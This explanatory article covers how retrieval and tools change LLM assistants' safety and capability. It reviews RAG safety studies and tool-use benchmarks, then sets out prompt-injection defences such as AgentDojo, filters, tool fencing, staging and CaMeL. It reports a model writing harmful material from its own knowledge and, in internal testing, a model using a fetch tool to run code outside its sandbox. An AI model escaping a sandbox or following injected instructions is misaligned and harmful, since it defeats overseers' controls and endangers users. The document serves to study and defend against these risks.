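| Model | No documents | Answer in the document | Same subject, no answer | Random |
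|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

A document containing the answer raised accuracy sharply in all five models. Documents on the same subject without the answer lowered accuracy in three models and raised it by no more than 2.3 points in the other two. By this measure, almost all of the increase came from having the answer in the text. The results on harmless questions had already shown that these models could find an answer in a document.

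But accuracy doesn't capture harmful details that differ from the expected answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three automated judges rate each response, and counted it as unsafe if at least two judged it unsafe. With documents on the same subject, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe responses about as often as without documents, or less often. Phi gave them slightly more often, and Qwen clearly more often. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents didn't contain what the user wanted, then supplied harmful material from its own knowledge.

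The prompts may have made some documents appear to improve safety. Models were told to use their own knowledge when they had no documents, but to answer only from the documents when they had them. If the documents were about gardening, a model could follow its instructions by replying that they didn't contain the answer. Such refusals became more common as the documents became less relevant, and they show that the model lacked information it was allowed to use, not that it was unwilling to help. The same model might answer if its developer let it use its own knowledge. An and colleagues tried both kinds of instruction and found little difference in safety, but most of their older models did not keep to the documents even when instructed to.

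Nawal and colleagues found stronger evidence of a change in willingness. Pages that argued against the harmful behaviour or warned of its dangers still raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25, an increase of 25%. Pages that directly provided what the request asked for raised it to 2.91. The rise from the discouraging pages was therefore about 40% as large, though this comparison is rough because the pages also differed in length, source and wording.

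The researchers then looked for the source of the harmful details, using two Qwen models and cases in which a warning page had raised the score. On the same five-point scale, the pages averaged about 2 and the answers more than 4. The harmful details were often absent from the page, so relevant text seems to prompt the model to use what it already knows. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability that an answer would begin like a refusal was 83% with no page and 18% with a warning page. It rose back to 65% when the researchers replaced the page's key terms but kept its warnings. Because the researchers selected cases in which the effect occurred, these figures help explain it but exaggerate its usual size.

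The two studies disagree much less when the same models are compared. Warning pages raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.93 points, and Qwen was also the model that became clearly less safe with same-subject documents in RAG-Safety-Bench. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose by only 0.17 and Gemma-3-12B's fell by 0.05. Neither change was statistically reliable, and both models stayed near or below their usual level in RAG-Safety-Bench. Four of Nawal and colleagues' eight models belong to the Qwen family, and their scores rose by 0.70 points on average, compared with 0.20 for the other four.

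These results probably mean that a document containing a harmful answer makes almost any of these models more dangerous, while a relevant document without the answer changes some models' willingness to answer and hardly affects others. Removing harmful documents from a collection should therefore help, but it won't be enough for a model like Qwen2.5-7B.

### Automated judges and refusal rates

Almost all these figures depend on automated judges, which often disagree. In RAG-Safety-Bench, agreement between pairs of safety judges was 0.66, 0.48 and 0.47, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, though the judges agreed on the broad trends. Nawal and colleagues' judge reached 0.74 against a human rater on a similar scale. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), which studies how models decide whether to retrieve a page for a harmful request, the judge and a human agreed on 86% of answers. Judging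 errors matter less when comparing conditions than when estimating how often a model is unsafe, provided the judge isn't biased for or against answers that draw on documents.

Refusal rates can also be misleading, because a model that doesn't refuse may still give a vague, mistaken or harmless answer. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested GPT-6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, with direct harmful requests. The model explicitly refused 46.0% of them on its own and 8.7% inside an agent for drug research. Yet the share of requests that it gave harmful answers to also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%.

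In Yu and colleagues' results, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to 85%, while its average safety score fell only from 4.93 to 4.76 out of 5. Safety did decline, but the refusal rates make the decline look larger.

### Evidence from newer models

Most of the controlled evidence comes from small open models. Nawal and colleagues tested eight models with between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models, because asking their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

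Nawal and colleagues repeated parts of their experiment on six closed models, and the effects were usually smaller. With copyright requests excluded, warning pages raised scores by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused most requests either way. The increases were larger for DeepSeek-V3 (0.22), Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.39) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.61). Five of the six models scored higher when they fetched the page in response to the harmful request than when they had fetched it beforehand, while DeepSeek-V3 scored lower.

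More recent models still show some effect from tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests that combined text and images. With tools, the share of requests that Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse rose from 13.6% to 18.1%, and for Opus 4.7 from 20.8% to 25.5%. These increases are modest, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of retrieved text from that of the rest of the tool setup.

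Retrieved text can also make a model more careful. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool could return an explanation that it had no adequate answer. This explanation made two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 more than three times as likely to decline unanswerable questions, and reduced invented answers by 84%. It had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which answered from memory instead. For them, the paper recommends putting the instruction in the system prompt, where developers put their own instructions. These models may give less weight to directions in search results, which would help protect them against injected instructions but would also make this safeguard less useful. The experiment was about unanswerable questions, so it doesn't show how the same models treat harmful ones.

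Training can change how a model responds to retrieved material. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that search agents gave harmful answers more often than the models they were built on, and that training the agents only to be useful made this worse. When the team rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for safe search queries as well as for safe and useful answers, its harmful output fell by more than 90%, and it answered ordinary questions about as well as a model trained only for usefulness.

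## Do retrieval and tools let the same model complete harder tasks?

A model can fail at a task because it lacks information, because it computes unreliably, or because it has no way to carry out a step. A tool that fixes one of these problems often doesn't fix the others.

The shop could run into all three. If a customer asks whether the manufacturer recalled a kettle last week, the model lacks the information because its training ended earlier. A search tool can find the notice. If the manager pastes in 1,137 orders with varying prices and discounts and asks for the total owed, the model has the information but must produce the sum one token at a time, and it may make a mistake. With a code tool, it can write a short program that adds exactly, although the total will still be wrong if the model has misunderstood the discounts. If the manager then asks the assistant to pay the refunds, it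 needs the `create_refund` tool.

Harder tasks often combine these obstacles. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to refund everyone who bought a recalled kettle. Let $p_I$ be the chance that it identifies the right orders, $p_C$ the chance that it then works out the right amounts, and $p_A$ the chance that it can then make the payments:

$$P(\text{success})=p_I\times p_C\times p_A$$

Without tools, the values might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0, so the assistant would always fail. Search might raise $p_I$ to 0.95, but the chance of success would still be zero. A refund tool that always works would by itself raise the chance of success to 0.30, and the assistant would pay the wrong people or the wrong amounts most of the time. With search, the refund tool and a code tool that raises $p_C$ to 0.98, the chance of success would be about 0.93.

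### Toolformer and compute-equivalent gain

Early work dealt mainly with information and computation. Hu and colleagues describe LaMDA, a dialogue model that could use a calculator and a translator. They also describe program-aided language models, which wrote code so that a computer could do the arithmetic. Toolformer, from 2023, learned when and how to call tools by inserting calls into its own training data. That training changed its parameters, so its results don't show what tools add to an unchanged model. The program-aided methods test this better because they relied on prompting alone.

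Also in 2023, Davidson and colleagues expressed the gain from such additions as equivalent training compute. They asked how much more computation a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement without the addition. If $S(C)$ is the score of a model trained with compute $C$, and $S^{+}(C)$ is its score with the addition, the compute-equivalent gain is the factor $g$ for which

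$$S(gC)=S^{+}(C)$$

Suppose a model scores 40% on a set of arithmetic problems by itself and 60% with a calculator. If a similar model needs ten times the training compute to score 60% without a calculator, the calculator improves the score on that test as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

This measure suits the order total, since a better-trained model may well add more reliably. It has no finite value for the recall notice or the payment, because more training on older text cannot supply news that a manufacturer announced last week, and no amount of training gives a model access to the shop's payment account.

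### Scores with and without tools in 2026

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects. Its creators meant the questions to be hard even for specialists and difficult to answer with a quick web search. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests of the model on HLE with reasoning alone and with tools for searching the web, fetching pages and running code. (Anthropic released a successor in November, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

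The table's scores for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5 come from Anthropic. The older scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 come from the magazine R&D World (2026), and the remaining older scores come from *Section 6*, part of an online summary of an earlier Anthropic system card. The last column divides the gain by the share of questions the model got wrong without tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of earlier errors |
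|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

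Every model did better with tools. Fable 5.1 gained the least, even relative to the number of errors it made without them. Newer models may know or work out on their own more of what older ones needed tools for, but the test conditions also changed.

Anthropic capped Fable 5.1 at one million tokens per question both with and without tools, though the model may have used more of its allowance when it had tools. *Humanity's Last Exam*, another page of the same online summary, gives a limit of three million tokens for Mythos Preview with tools but doesn't give one for the runs without tools. Some of Mythos Preview's 7.9-point gain could come from reading and thinking for longer. For the GPT and Gemini models, the tables give scores but not the effort allowed, so readers can't tell whether the comparison was equal.

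Search can also raise a model's HLE score by finding the answers, since the test is published online. In the Fable 5.1 tests, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss HLE and had Claude Opus 5 review every transcript. Anthropic marked an answer wrong if the model had taken it from an HLE-specific source. The summary describes the same precautions for Mythos Preview, with Opus 4.6 as the reviewer. These precautions make it unlikely that found answers explain most of the gain, but the reviewer could still have missed a copy on a site that wasn't blocked. The tables for the GPT and Gemini models don't show what precautions applied.

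Because the tools were provided together, the HLE scores can't show how much of the gain came from finding information and how much from running code. A tool for finding information can also be used to run code. In internal testing, Anthropic found that when a fetch tool accepted any address, a model could use it to send its own JavaScript to public web services, which would run the code outside Anthropic's sandbox. The model could make arbitrary web requests this way, so Anthropic restricted which addresses the tool could open.

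On ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems, tools made less difference. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. Anthropic ran each problem four times, so the difference is 5 correct answers out of 196. The problems came from abstracts of papers posted in June 2026, and Anthropic could not rule out that some of those abstracts were in the training data. If they were, that would raise both scores and leave less room for tools to improve them. If the tools included web search, the model could also have looked up the abstracts.

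A model's score with tools shows little about how much the tools helped unless there is also a score without them. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces a table in which that model scores 57.2% on HLE with tools, but the table has no matching score without tools.

### The same chart, pasted or read through a tool

Tools might also help by changing how a model reads information it could have had without them. Turk (2026) tested this in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* with the records of cancer patients. The cases came from tumor boards, groups of specialists who meet to agree on treatment.

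Turk altered a fact in a patient's chart and checked whether the model's treatment recommendations changed accordingly. For example, if the chart no longer records an operation, the model should stop recommending post-operative treatment. A second model compared the recommendations from before and after the alteration. It gave 1 point if they changed in the direction Turk had specified in advance, 0.5 if the first model acknowledged the alteration but kept the same recommendations, and 0 if nothing changed.

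Turk compared giving a model the whole chart in its prompt with leaving the chart out and having the model use a tool, `read_chart_section`, to read any of ten sections. The comparison covered 100 altered cases per model (99 for one), all involving a patient's history of surgery.

| Model | Average score, chart in prompt | Average score, chart through tool | Fully correct, chart in prompt | Fully correct, chart through tool |
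|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0% | 27.3% | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 23.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.5% | 23.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17.0% | 23.0% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.5% | 16.0% | 4% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 3% | 0% |

Reading the chart through the tool raised the average score for five of the six models, by 2.5 to 20.3 points. Much of this gain came from half marks, which models received for acknowledging an alteration without changing their recommendation. Grok's 6-point gain came entirely from half marks, since it was fully correct equally often in both conditions. GPT-5.4 read the same sections as the other models, but its average score did not change.

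Both conditions used the same altered charts, so the tool could not supply any facts that the full prompt lacked, and it probably supplied fewer. The tool returned at most 8 kilobytes (roughly 8,000 characters) per section, and the models made about seven or eight calls per case. Eight calls could return about 64,000 characters, while the median chart had about 80,000.

The gain must therefore have come from the way the models read and worked through the chart. They may use an entry more readily when it arrives in a short, labelled section than when it is in a long prompt. But the models also alternated between reasoning and reading when they had the tool, whereas with the chart in the prompt they summarised the case before making recommendations. A summary that left out the surgery could have hidden the alteration. Turk acknowledges that the experiment does not isolate tool use, and proposes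 giving each model the exact passages its tool returned, without the cycle of calls. Nawal and colleagues made a similar comparison for harmful requests by pasting in the same web pages that a tool could fetch.

A higher score may not mean better medical advice. Some alterations removed the entry for an operation but left notes elsewhere that described the patient as "post-op". A model that saw both might reasonably treat the missing entry as a clerical error, keep its recommendation and score zero. A model that read only part of the chart could miss the contradiction and score higher because it had less information. Medical professionals checked 49 of the surgery cases, and at least one of them flagged 29 as medically incoherent, including one with an operation meant to cure a patient whose cancer had already spread. The experiment is decent evidence that how a model accesses information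 can change its answers, but much weaker evidence that it improves treatment.

### Retrieving procedures, experience and tools

A host program can also retrieve stored instructions for a task, which developers often call a skill. The shop might save one for damage claims, with steps to ask for a photograph, check the delivery date, look for a recall and then propose a refund. The program would add it to the context only when a customer reported damage. Hu and colleagues cite Voyager, an agent for simulated environments that kept acquiring and refining skills without changing its model's parameters.

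The same model may complete a task it previously failed if its context includes stored experience, a record of earlier attempts. In a method called Reflexion, an agent writes comments on a failed attempt and uses them when it tries again. For example, if a refund failed because the customer's card had expired, a saved note could stop a shop's AI assistant from repeating the mistake.

A system can also retrieve tool definitions. A company may have hundreds of tools, and their schemas take up context and give the model more chances to pick the wrong tool. Franko (2026), in *Instruction-Tool Retrieval (ITR)*, proposes searching the instructions and the tools at every step and adding only the best matches to the context. By default, the model sees four pieces of instruction and two tools, plus a short set of safety rules that is always included.

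The search helps determine which actions are available. If it returns `search_policy` and `get_order` but leaves out `create_refund`, the assistant may be unable to refund a customer who is owed money, even though the shop has the right tool and the model knows how to use it. Franko's design reduces this risk by letting the model ask for a wider search when its tools seem insufficient. Hiding a tool's definition is not enough for security, because Franko's prompt only asks the model to avoid hidden tools. A model that guessed a hidden tool's name could still use it unless the host program rejects the call.

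Franko gives a simple model of the trade-off. If there are $N$ tools and one is right, the chance of choosing it is roughly

$$P(\text{correct})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta(N-1)}$$

where $\alpha$ stands for how clear the right tool's description is and $\beta$ for how much each wrong tool interferes. If a search cuts the list to $m$ tools and keeps the right one with probability $r$, the chance becomes

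$$P(\text{correct})\approx r\times\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta(m-1)}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 2% of $\alpha$. With 40 tools, the model chooses correctly about 56% of the time. Using search to cut the list to two tools raises this to 93% if the search keeps the right tool 95% of the time, but lowers it to 49% if the search keeps the right tool only half the time.

On Franko's 100 tasks, retrieval raised the share of steps with a correct tool call from 62% to 82% and cut the instructions and tool definitions from 30,000 tokens per step to 1,500. The advantage grew with the number of tools, from 10 percentage points with 8 tools to 31 with 120. When the search returned one tool and the model could not ask for more, 6.1% of tasks failed because the right tool was hidden, compared with 2.4% when the search returned two tools and the model could widen it. These results need to be repeated elsewhere,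 because they come from one small benchmark and Franko's validation consists mostly of checking that the reported figures agree with one another.

### When the search misses the right tools

Tool retrieval works much worse when people ask for things indirectly. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is a test with 1,228 working tools in ten areas, including travel, finance and email. Many of its tasks have a simple and a hard version of the request. The simple version might ask the system to sort hotels by review score, while the hard version asks for "hotels with good record".

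He and colleagues then had search programs pick 20 tools for each request. The programs found 84% to 95% of the tools needed for simple requests and 46% to 59% for hard ones. The researchers suggest that the programs match requests to tool descriptions by similarity of meaning, and so miss needs that a request only implies.

The table shows how this affected Claude 4 on the hard requests. An exact match means the model chose exactly the right set of tools. In the rows marked "step by step", the model could see the result of each call before deciding on the next.

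| How Claude 4 received its tools | Exact match | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| All tools for the subject area | 44.5% | 51.7% |
| 20 tools from that area, retrieved once | 2.8–3.3% | 24.1–27.7% |
| 20 tools from the whole collection, retrieved once | 1.2–1.5% | 16.4–18.9% |
| Step by step, all tools for the subject area | 46.3% | 41.8% |
| Step by step, retrieved once | 3.1% | 13.9% |
| Step by step, retrieved again before each step | 47.2% | 43.8% |

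Retrieving tools once almost eliminated exact matches, which is not very surprising because the tasks needed from three to more than ten tools. If a search independently finds each tool with a probability of 0.58, it finds all five tools for a task about 7% of the time ($0.58^5$). The model also has to choose correctly among the tools it receives. The accuracy of final answers fell less than the rate of exact matches, perhaps because a model can sometimes answer from memory or with different tools.

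Searching again before each step restored the exact-match rate. After the first few calls, the model has results to work with and may describe what it needs next more explicitly than the user did. A search for "sort hotels by rating" is more likely to find the right tool than a search for the user's original words. On simple requests, a single search with the best search program raised Claude 4's exact matches from 84.6% to 90.6%, because the user had already named what was needed.

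The models of late 2026 are well ahead of Claude 4 and may interpret indirect requests better. They would still depend on the search, because a model cannot choose a tool that the host program never shows it.

### Ability in the weights and ability of the system

Some people argue that tools only reveal ability already in the model's weights. There is good evidence that performance with the same tools depends on the model. In He and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 had an exact-match rate of 13.5% and Claude 4 had 44.5% with the same tools and the same hard requests. GPT-5.4 did not improve, even though it read the same chart sections as the models that did. A search tool is also of little use to a model that writes poor queries or misreads the results.

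One test of the claim is whether the model could have succeeded without tools, given unlimited time to think. It might have totaled the 1,137 orders by adding slowly and checking its work, in which case the code tool made an existing ability faster and more reliable. But no amount of thinking would have let it work out last week's recall notice or pay a customer. "Revealing" is the wrong word for those tasks, because the tools supplied something that was not in the model's weights.

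The opposing view is that the model and its tools should be evaluated together. noze discusses a score that rose from 63 to 99 when the adapter changed, and argues that such a score "measures the complete system". It considers both figures legitimate as long as whoever quotes one also gives the configuration. The higher figure matches the 99.9% that The Next Web (2026) reports for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning.

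A shop deciding whether to launch an assistant is right to test the complete system, because that is what customers will use. But the result may not hold with a different host program. Claude 4's exact-match rate was 3.1% or 47.2%, depending on how often the host program searched for tools.

Developers have a harder time measuring what other people could do with a model, because those people may connect it to tools the developers never tried. A score without tools will often understate what people could do with the model, and a score with one set of tools may also do so. Developers would need to test the model with several well-built sets of tools and report the token limits and blocked sites along with the scores.

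## How can a model use tools without retrieved text deciding what they do?

Assistant E pays refunds without an employee's approval, so anything that influences its calls to `create_refund` also influences where the shop's money goes. E has to read the customer's message for evidence about the kettle, but the message can also contain instructions. Even an honest customer includes an instruction when they write "please refund my order".

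Suppose three customers with $80 orders write to E. Ana's message contains text telling the assistant to refund a friend's order as well. Ben asks for $800. Cleo says that her kettle arrived cracked, when she actually dropped it. The shop never allows what Ana and Ben want, but its policy would allow Cleo's request if her claim were true. Defences against prompt injection can therefore do a lot to stop Ana and Ben but very little to stop Cleo.

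### Measuring how often attacks succeed

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test built from pairs of tasks. Each pair combines a task the agent's user wants done, such as counting the day's appointments, with an injection task an attacker wants done, such as getting a copy of the user's security code. The attacker's text is in an email, file or web page that the agent reads while it works on the user's task. The first version simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairs.

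Ordinary code checks the simulated accounts afterwards, for example to see whether an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. They report three figures: how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly during one, and how often the attacker's task succeeds. All three matter because an agent that never calls a tool would resist every attack but be useless. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well.

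The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used AgentDojo to test an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model using some of the office tasks and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so the first rate was low mostly because the attacks were old. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and chat settings.

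CAISI also repeated attacks for five injection tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always include a success, so the 80% figure suggests that some attacks fail nearly every time. The average also counts sending a harmless email and stealing a user's files equally, so CAISI recommends reporting results by task.

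The strongest models of 2026 resist known attacks much better. Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions in attacking AI models, assembled 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with a single attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, they succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and in 24% to 53% against most others.

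Attackers who adapt to their target succeed more often. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's other tests. The filters check tool results for injected instructions.

| Setting | Source of the attacks | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | A program trained on the same scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, same scenarios | A stronger version of that program | 56.87% | 12.80% |
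| Controlling a computer, 14 scenarios | A program optimised on the same scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 0%, with an added check on actions |

The coding attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, which is more than most real attackers would get. Even with the filters on, the stronger version succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

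But every one of its successes without filters was against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. A separate classifier for cybersecurity misuse had diverted about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks worked, but it may have faced easier ones because the classifier determined which requests it received. Developers need to test the whole system, because in this case a safeguard against one danger sent requests to a model that was easier to hijack.

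### Training the model and filtering what it reads

The results for Fable 5.1 suggest that training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text can work well, but it gives no guarantee. In reply to NIST's questions about agent security, Anthropic (2026) writes that "No model will ever be perfectly robust to all adversarial inputs". E also has to learn a finer distinction, because a customer may ask for a refund but may not change the rules for granting it.

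A filter is a second program that examines text before the model acts on it, so an attack has to get past both. The filter that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024 flagged so much harmless text that the agent completed far fewer tasks. When attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can flag more harmless messages than attacks. Suppose one message in 1,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but also flags 2% of harmless messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it would catch 90 attacks, miss 10 and flag 1,998 harmless messages.

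A good filter might catch Ana's message, which contains text aimed at the model. Cleo's message contains only a false statement about a kettle, so there is no injection to detect.

### Narrower tools and credentials

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access it needs for its task. Anthropic applies this to what each tool can do as well as to which tools an agent gets. For example, an agent that makes payments may only need to pay certain recipients. In its reply to NIST, Anthropic argues that developers should ask how much damage a hijacked model could do, as well as how easily someone could hijack it.

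*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes two ways to narrow what an agent can do. *Tool provisioning* means choosing which tools the agent has. The shop could offer `create_refund` only in conversations with a logged-in customer who has a recent order. *Tool fencing* keeps a tool available but restricts its use. A fence can limit the tool's targets, so that `create_refund` accepts only the logged-in customer's orders, or its arguments, so that the amount cannot exceed what the customer paid.

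These fences stop both Ana and Ben. The model may write a call for the friend's order or for $800, but the tool's code rejects it before any money moves, even if the model has been completely fooled. The fences depend on the shop identifying the customer correctly, which the host program should do from the login and never from an order number in the message.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple form of provisioning in which the model chose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted text. If the user wanted a summary of emails, the model could select the tool for reading email and leave out the one for sending it. This lowered the attack success rate for GPT-4o to 7.5%. It worked well because many user tasks only required reading, while the attacks required writing.

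However, in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. Assistant E has this problem because honest and dishonest customers both need `create_refund`. The method also fails when the agent cannot determine in advance which tools it will need. And if an agent keeps its context from one task to the next, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until the right tool becomes available.

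### Staged and committed refunds

Safin and Balta's third way of limiting an agent is *write staging*, in which the agent's call creates a draft or pending record and a separate step makes it final. They distinguish changes that are easy to undo, such as an editable draft, from committed changes that are hard to undo, such as a payment. Staging keeps a change easy to undo until the separate step commits it.

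| | Committed refund | Staged refund |
|---|---|---|
| What the model's call does | Sends $80 to the customer | Creates a pending refund of $80 |
| What has to happen next | Nothing | A separate step, which the model cannot trigger, releases the money |
| How the shop corrects a mistake | It asks the customer to pay again | It deletes the pending refund |
| What the assistant can truthfully tell the customer | "We have sent your refund" | "Your refund is awaiting release" |

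Staging a refund gives the shop time to cancel it before the money is sent. Who must approve the refund is a separate choice, so a staged refund need not wait for an employee as assistant D's does. The shop could hold E's refunds until the evening, compare them with one another and release the ordinary ones automatically. That comparison might show that Cleo has reported five broken kettles this year, which one message to E would not reveal. Staging prevents mistakes only if a person or program checks the pending refunds.

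Which actions are easy to undo depends on the setting. Safin and Balta describe a public body that uses an agent to email incoming documents to the right department. They class these emails as reversible, partly because the recipients can correct an error. Kovalenko and Redchych treat sending any email as irreversible, which is safer when the recipient could be an attacker, because an attacker will not return the document. Safin and Balta illustrate their methods with two real designs but don't measure how many mistakes or attacks the methods prevent.

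### Choosing the actions before reading the text

A developer can also have the model choose its actions before it sees any untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this plan-then-execute. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. The assistant commits to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails the boss. A hostile calendar entry then cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

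This protects a user from text written by strangers, but it does not protect the shop from its own customers if the model reads Ana's message before making the plan. The shop has to treat the message as untrusted text and have the model plan from the shop's rules alone.

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software passes the quarantined model's results to the privileged model, either as placeholders that hide their contents or in a restricted form such as a number or a yes-or-no answer.

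The same idea limits the damage one text can do when a system handles many. If the shop processed a thousand refund requests in one context, Ana's message could affect everyone else's refund. If a separate quarantined model reads each message and returns only "yes" or "no", her message can affect only her own refund.

### CaMeL and the tracking of untrusted data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025, takes this further. The privileged model writes its plan as a computer program, and the system tracks where each piece of data came from. For the refund, the program might look like this:

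```python
order = get_order(session.order_number)
claim = quarantined_model("Does this report damage? yes/no", message)

if claim == "yes" and message.has_photo and order.days_since_delivery <= 30:
    create_refund(order.number, order.total_in_cents)
```

The privileged model writes this program from the shop's refund rules and the descriptions of its tools, without seeing the customer's message. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the order from the shop's database and labels the result "shop". It then gives the message to the quarantined model and labels the answer "customer". If the conditions hold, the program reaches `create_refund`, and the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments before making the call. The shop's policy might require the order number and amount to come from the shop's records. Here they do, so the refund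 goes through.

Labels have to survive calculations, or an attacker's number could lose its label when the program adds something to it. In the usual approach, a value computed from two others carries the labels of both:

$$L\big(f(a,b)\big)=L(a)\cup L(b)$$

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) separates the two protections that such a system combines. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner stops an attacker from choosing the actions, and tracking the data stops the attacker's values from reaching sensitive functions. In the example, nothing Ana writes can add a call to the program, and Ben's $800 never reaches `create_refund`, even if the quarantined model does whatever their messages tell it. Both protections depend on the interpreter working correctly, the shop's policy being sound and the privileged model having written the right program.

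The protection makes the system less flexible. Suppose only the kettle's lid is broken, and the shop wants to refund $30 instead of $80. The program has to get the broken part from the customer's message before it can look up the price. The price comes from the shop's records, but the customer's words determined which price the program fetched, so the price carries both labels and the policy rejects it.

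The shop could let the customer influence the choice among a few listed parts. FIDES, another system that tracks information in this way, has a similar exception. Garby and colleagues explain that FIDES can let values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, pass a policy because their influence is limited, though its developers left the exception off in their own evaluation. The number of possibilities is an imperfect guide to the risk, since Cleo's false claim contributes only a "yes" to the program but is still enough to obtain $80.

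The system also needs at least one extra model call to read the message, and someone has to write a policy for every sensitive tool. The planner cannot change its approach after seeing what the tools return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that answers questions from a database. If the model never sees the query's results, it cannot tell whether they answer the question.

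### Claude Code's read-only default

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025) described Claude Code as read-only by default. Claude could read the files in the folder where the user had started it but needed permission to change code or systems. A hostile comment in a downloaded file could therefore influence what Claude wrote about the code, but it could not lead to a change unless the user approved the change or had already permitted that kind of action.

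This default no longer applies to many users. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in "auto mode" unless the user has fixed a different setting (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). In this mode, an automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes documentation that describes a separate classifier model, which looks for actions that go beyond the task or seem to have been prompted by hostile content.

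The old rule required permission for any change to a file, whatever the reason. The new check depends on a model's judgement, which can be wrong, but it works when users would have approved a request without reading it. In Anthropic's browsing tests, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, but the attackers had developed them against an older model and had not adapted them to auto mode.

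Claude Code also has a Plan Mode, which Anthropic describes as a read-only phase. Claude studies the code, asks questions and presents a plan before it changes any file. This protection differs from plan-then-execute because Claude makes the plan after reading the files. Hostile text in the files can therefore influence the plan, and the user has to notice if it does.

### False information and permitted actions

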